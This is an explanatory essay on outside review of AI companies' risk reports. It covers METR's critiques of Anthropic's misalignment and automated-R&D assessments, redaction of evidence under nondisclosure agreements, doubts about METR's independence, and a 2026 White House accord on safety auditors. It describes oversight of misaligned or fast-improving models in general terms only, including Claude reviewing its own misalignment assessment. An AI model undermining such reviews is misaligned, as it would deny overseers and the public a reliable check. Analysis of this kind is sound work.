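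METR found another weakness in Anthropic's report by reading a public document. The report relied partly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic's published account of the model showed that three of them had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

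METR was most critical in May 2026, when it reviewed a section of an Anthropic report on whether AI could automate research and so contribute to a catastrophe. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from the models covered was very low but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. For instance, Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no". METR said that it was relying on evidence that came out later, and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which takes Anthropic's planned changes into account, reaches the same verdict.

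Unlike a journal editor, METR could not send that section back. But it distinguished between a true conclusion and a well-supported one, which is more useful to readers than a rejection would be.

#### More access, more redaction

Anthropic has from the beginning had some control over what METR publishes, because METR signs nondisclosure agreements. How much this control matters seems to depend on how much METR has seen.

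| Publication | What Anthropic could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Check the review before publication | Changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Redact, or veto publication | Had METR reword one minor issue |
| Misalignment review, 20 October 2026 | Redact, or veto publication | Redacted nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, 5 November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

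The misalignment review was fairly light. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report. They made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

In its much more ambitious acceleration assessment, METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

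Readers have to take much of that on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, that the information could help other AI developers move faster, is a respectable one. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but readers who doubt them can't check the reasoning for mistakes the way they can with any of the reviews of Carlsmith's report.

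METR's access exposed a difference between what Anthropic wrote in public and in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public wording was accurate, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

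METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. It also found that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

#### How independent is METR?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR can't hold Anthropic to account because it isn't really independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

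METR published its criticism that Anthropic's report failed to support its conclusion. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to do that, so it is some evidence against the charge of bias. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because METR depends on Anthropic for access and would have far less to review without it. Open Philanthropy's reviewers depended on their funder for money at most, and could have criticised the public draft without its help.

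Anthropic has since given METR better terms. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month after Gyges's article, that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. It also set out standards for evaluators, who shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic was already working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

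Anthropic still decides whom to invite. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to oversee the company's public mission, can request an outside review of a risk report, which would be closer to having an independent editor. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust hadn't used that power for the August 2026 report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, even though the document is about whether Claude can be trusted.

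METR has also tried writing the risk assessment itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This way, the companies don't get to frame the argument first.

### The auditors promised to the White House

Outside review may soon spread to more companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

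The accord had no deadlines at first, but the White House published some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

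It also isn't clear whether the public will see what the auditors find. The White House's list of five commitments doesn't include publishing an auditor's report, or even a summary. Anthropic has separately promised that METR will publish its results, but METR's November assessment shows how much a company can still remove.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argued in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors. Schellman sells this kind of audit, so it would gain from stricter rules, but her question is fair. Under the current commitments, a company could hire an auditor on the last day of December, show the findings only to its board, and still meet all of them.
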